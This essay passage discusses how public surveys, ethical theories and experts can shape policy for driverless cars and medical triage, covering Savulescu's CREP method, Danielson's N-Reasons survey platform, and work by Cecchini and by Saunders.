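In another of Savulescu's examples, a hospital can give 20 more years of life to either a 35-year-old or a 50-year-old patient. Utilitarians have no reason to prefer either, but survey respondents strongly preferred the younger patient. Savulescu suggests that the younger patient may deserve more because he has had less of a good life so far. That may be a good argument, but finding a principle that supports the public's view will prove very little if theorists can look for a new one whenever the usual ones don't. A ministry could reduce this danger by publishing its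 list of theories before it looks at the survey results.

Savulescu now allows policymakers to modify theories as well as intuitions when the two conflict, but admits that it is "not exactly clear how we decide which to modify".

CREP rejects any preference that most reasonable theories reject, so it makes no difference whether 10% or 90% of people favour saving women first. Public answers influence the result only when the theories disagree, but the survey is still useful because a ministry is most likely to need help with those questions. Surveys can also suggest distinctions that a theorist might have missed, as when respondents tossed a coin over small differences in life expectancy.

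Survey data have already influenced a proposed rule for hospitals. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Savulescu and the ethicist Dominic Wilkinson developed a procedure for allocating scarce ventilators. Its compulsory first step considers each patient's chance of survival and how long they would need the ventilator. Of ten patients given ventilators, an average of two will survive if each has a 20% chance, and eight if each has an 80% chance. Savulescu and Wilkinson made this step compulsory because they judged it the least controversial and because saving more people was the strongest relevant preference in the Moral Machine, which asked about imaginary cars. But Savulescu says that they didn't try to bring theories and public values into coherence, so this wasn't a full trial of CREP.

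In *Eliciting normative judgments for ethically and politically legitimate policy-making*, Tsiakiri, Yeo and Savulescu (2026) argue that CREP can give a policy more legitimacy than a referendum because it can consider people's reasons and the conditions they attach to their support, and can filter out bias. Officials would learn little more from a referendum on age than the share who voted yes. But a voter on the losing side knows that her vote counted as much as anyone else's. If officials discarded her answer as biased, she would have good reason to ask who had judged it and how she could appeal.

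### Votes that come with reasons

Researchers can ask for a reason along with each answer. Danielson (2015) describes N-Reasons, an online survey platform on which participants answer yes, no or neutral and must either write a reason or select someone else's. They see the reasons with the number of votes for each, and can divide their own vote among several. The platform splits people into groups averaging 53, so a typical participant has only four to six ranked reasons to read on a page.

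Danielson counted 826 participants in the platform's Robot Ethics Survey, many of them university students. One question concerned a driverless train that would hit five people unless it turned onto a side track, where it would hit one. About 37% of votes favoured turning, 37% were neutral and 26% were against. In an earlier study with a human at the switch, 90% approved of turning the train.

Many participants gave reasons that had nothing to do with trading one life for five, so those totals are not clear evidence that people don't want machines to make that trade. In one class, 84% of the vote went to a neutral answer whose author thought the train should simply stop. In another, 38% went to a "no" justified by the claim that the five "deserved to die for walking on the track". An analyst who saw only the totals might have mistaken the first group for undecided people and the second for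 defenders of individual rights.

The same thing happened when a student in Danielson's group used the platform to ask about the version with a human at the switch. Of the 73 participants, 36 supported a "strong yes" answer written by someone who assumed that the bystander could also shout a warning to the person on the side track. These 36 may not have been willing to kill one person to save five.

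Danielson also found that participants blamed the people on the tracks only when a machine was in control. He suggests that people expect a lot from machines and shift the blame to humans when something goes wrong. However, the 73 participants in the version with a human in control were paid online workers, so the difference may come partly from who answered.

The platform also keeps the number of reasons to read manageable. On the train question, only 112 received votes from anyone other than their authors, so a ministry could read them all. The ministry could then set aside answers based on a misunderstanding, and an engineer could learn whether people who saved the girl were thinking of her remaining years or her innocence.

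When reasons are collected this way, one that is popular early on may attract more votes just because it is near the top of the page. A reason that rises to the top in several of the separate groups probably didn't get there by luck. It is harder to tell whether people chose an answer for the reason they selected or picked a respectable reason afterwards.

### Experts as partners and as objectors

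Cecchini and colleagues favour a hybrid method for driverless cars that combines ordinary people's intuitions, the judgments of ethicists and policymakers, and the practical expertise of engineers and drivers. Their studies of everyday driving include ethicists and students.

The researchers used a questionnaire to sort nearly all the ethicists into three groups of similar size, according to whether they put most weight on character, duties or consequences in moral questions. These differences had no detectable effect on how the ethicists judged the drivers. For instance, those who cared most about duties didn't react more strongly to a broken traffic rule. Cecchini and colleagues take this as a sign that engineers could build on judgments that ethicists share despite holding different theories.

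That would be useful for CREP, because a ministry could sometimes act on shared verdicts without deciding which theories to include. But Cecchini and colleagues acknowledge that ethicists may disagree more when lives are at stake.

In the second study, 146 students watched similar scenes on a 360-degree screen. On a ten-point scale, they rated drivers who obeyed traffic rules about 0.9 points higher than drivers who broke them. This result matches that of the ethicists who watched videos, but not that of the ethicists who read the stories. A ministry would therefore have to show experts and the public the same material before counting their agreement as evidence.

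*How Bioethicists Can Contribute to Democratic Deliberation* (Saunders, 2026) defends a more limited role for ethicists. They could comment on draft laws and raise objections, but not make or veto policy. Their narrow range of backgrounds would then do less harm, because other people could still raise objections that the ethicists had missed. Ethicists could also speak for people whom democratic procedures leave out. Children, unlike the grandmother in Lin's crash, can't vote in a referendum and are usually too young for a citizens' assembly, although a rule about age may decide whether they live.

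Under such an arrangement, the ethicists would object to a popular proposal to save women before men, and parliament would have to decide whether the objection was good enough. Men would have less protection than under CREP, which would exclude the proposal because the theories agree in rejecting it. But if the ethicists were wrong, elected representatives could overrule them.
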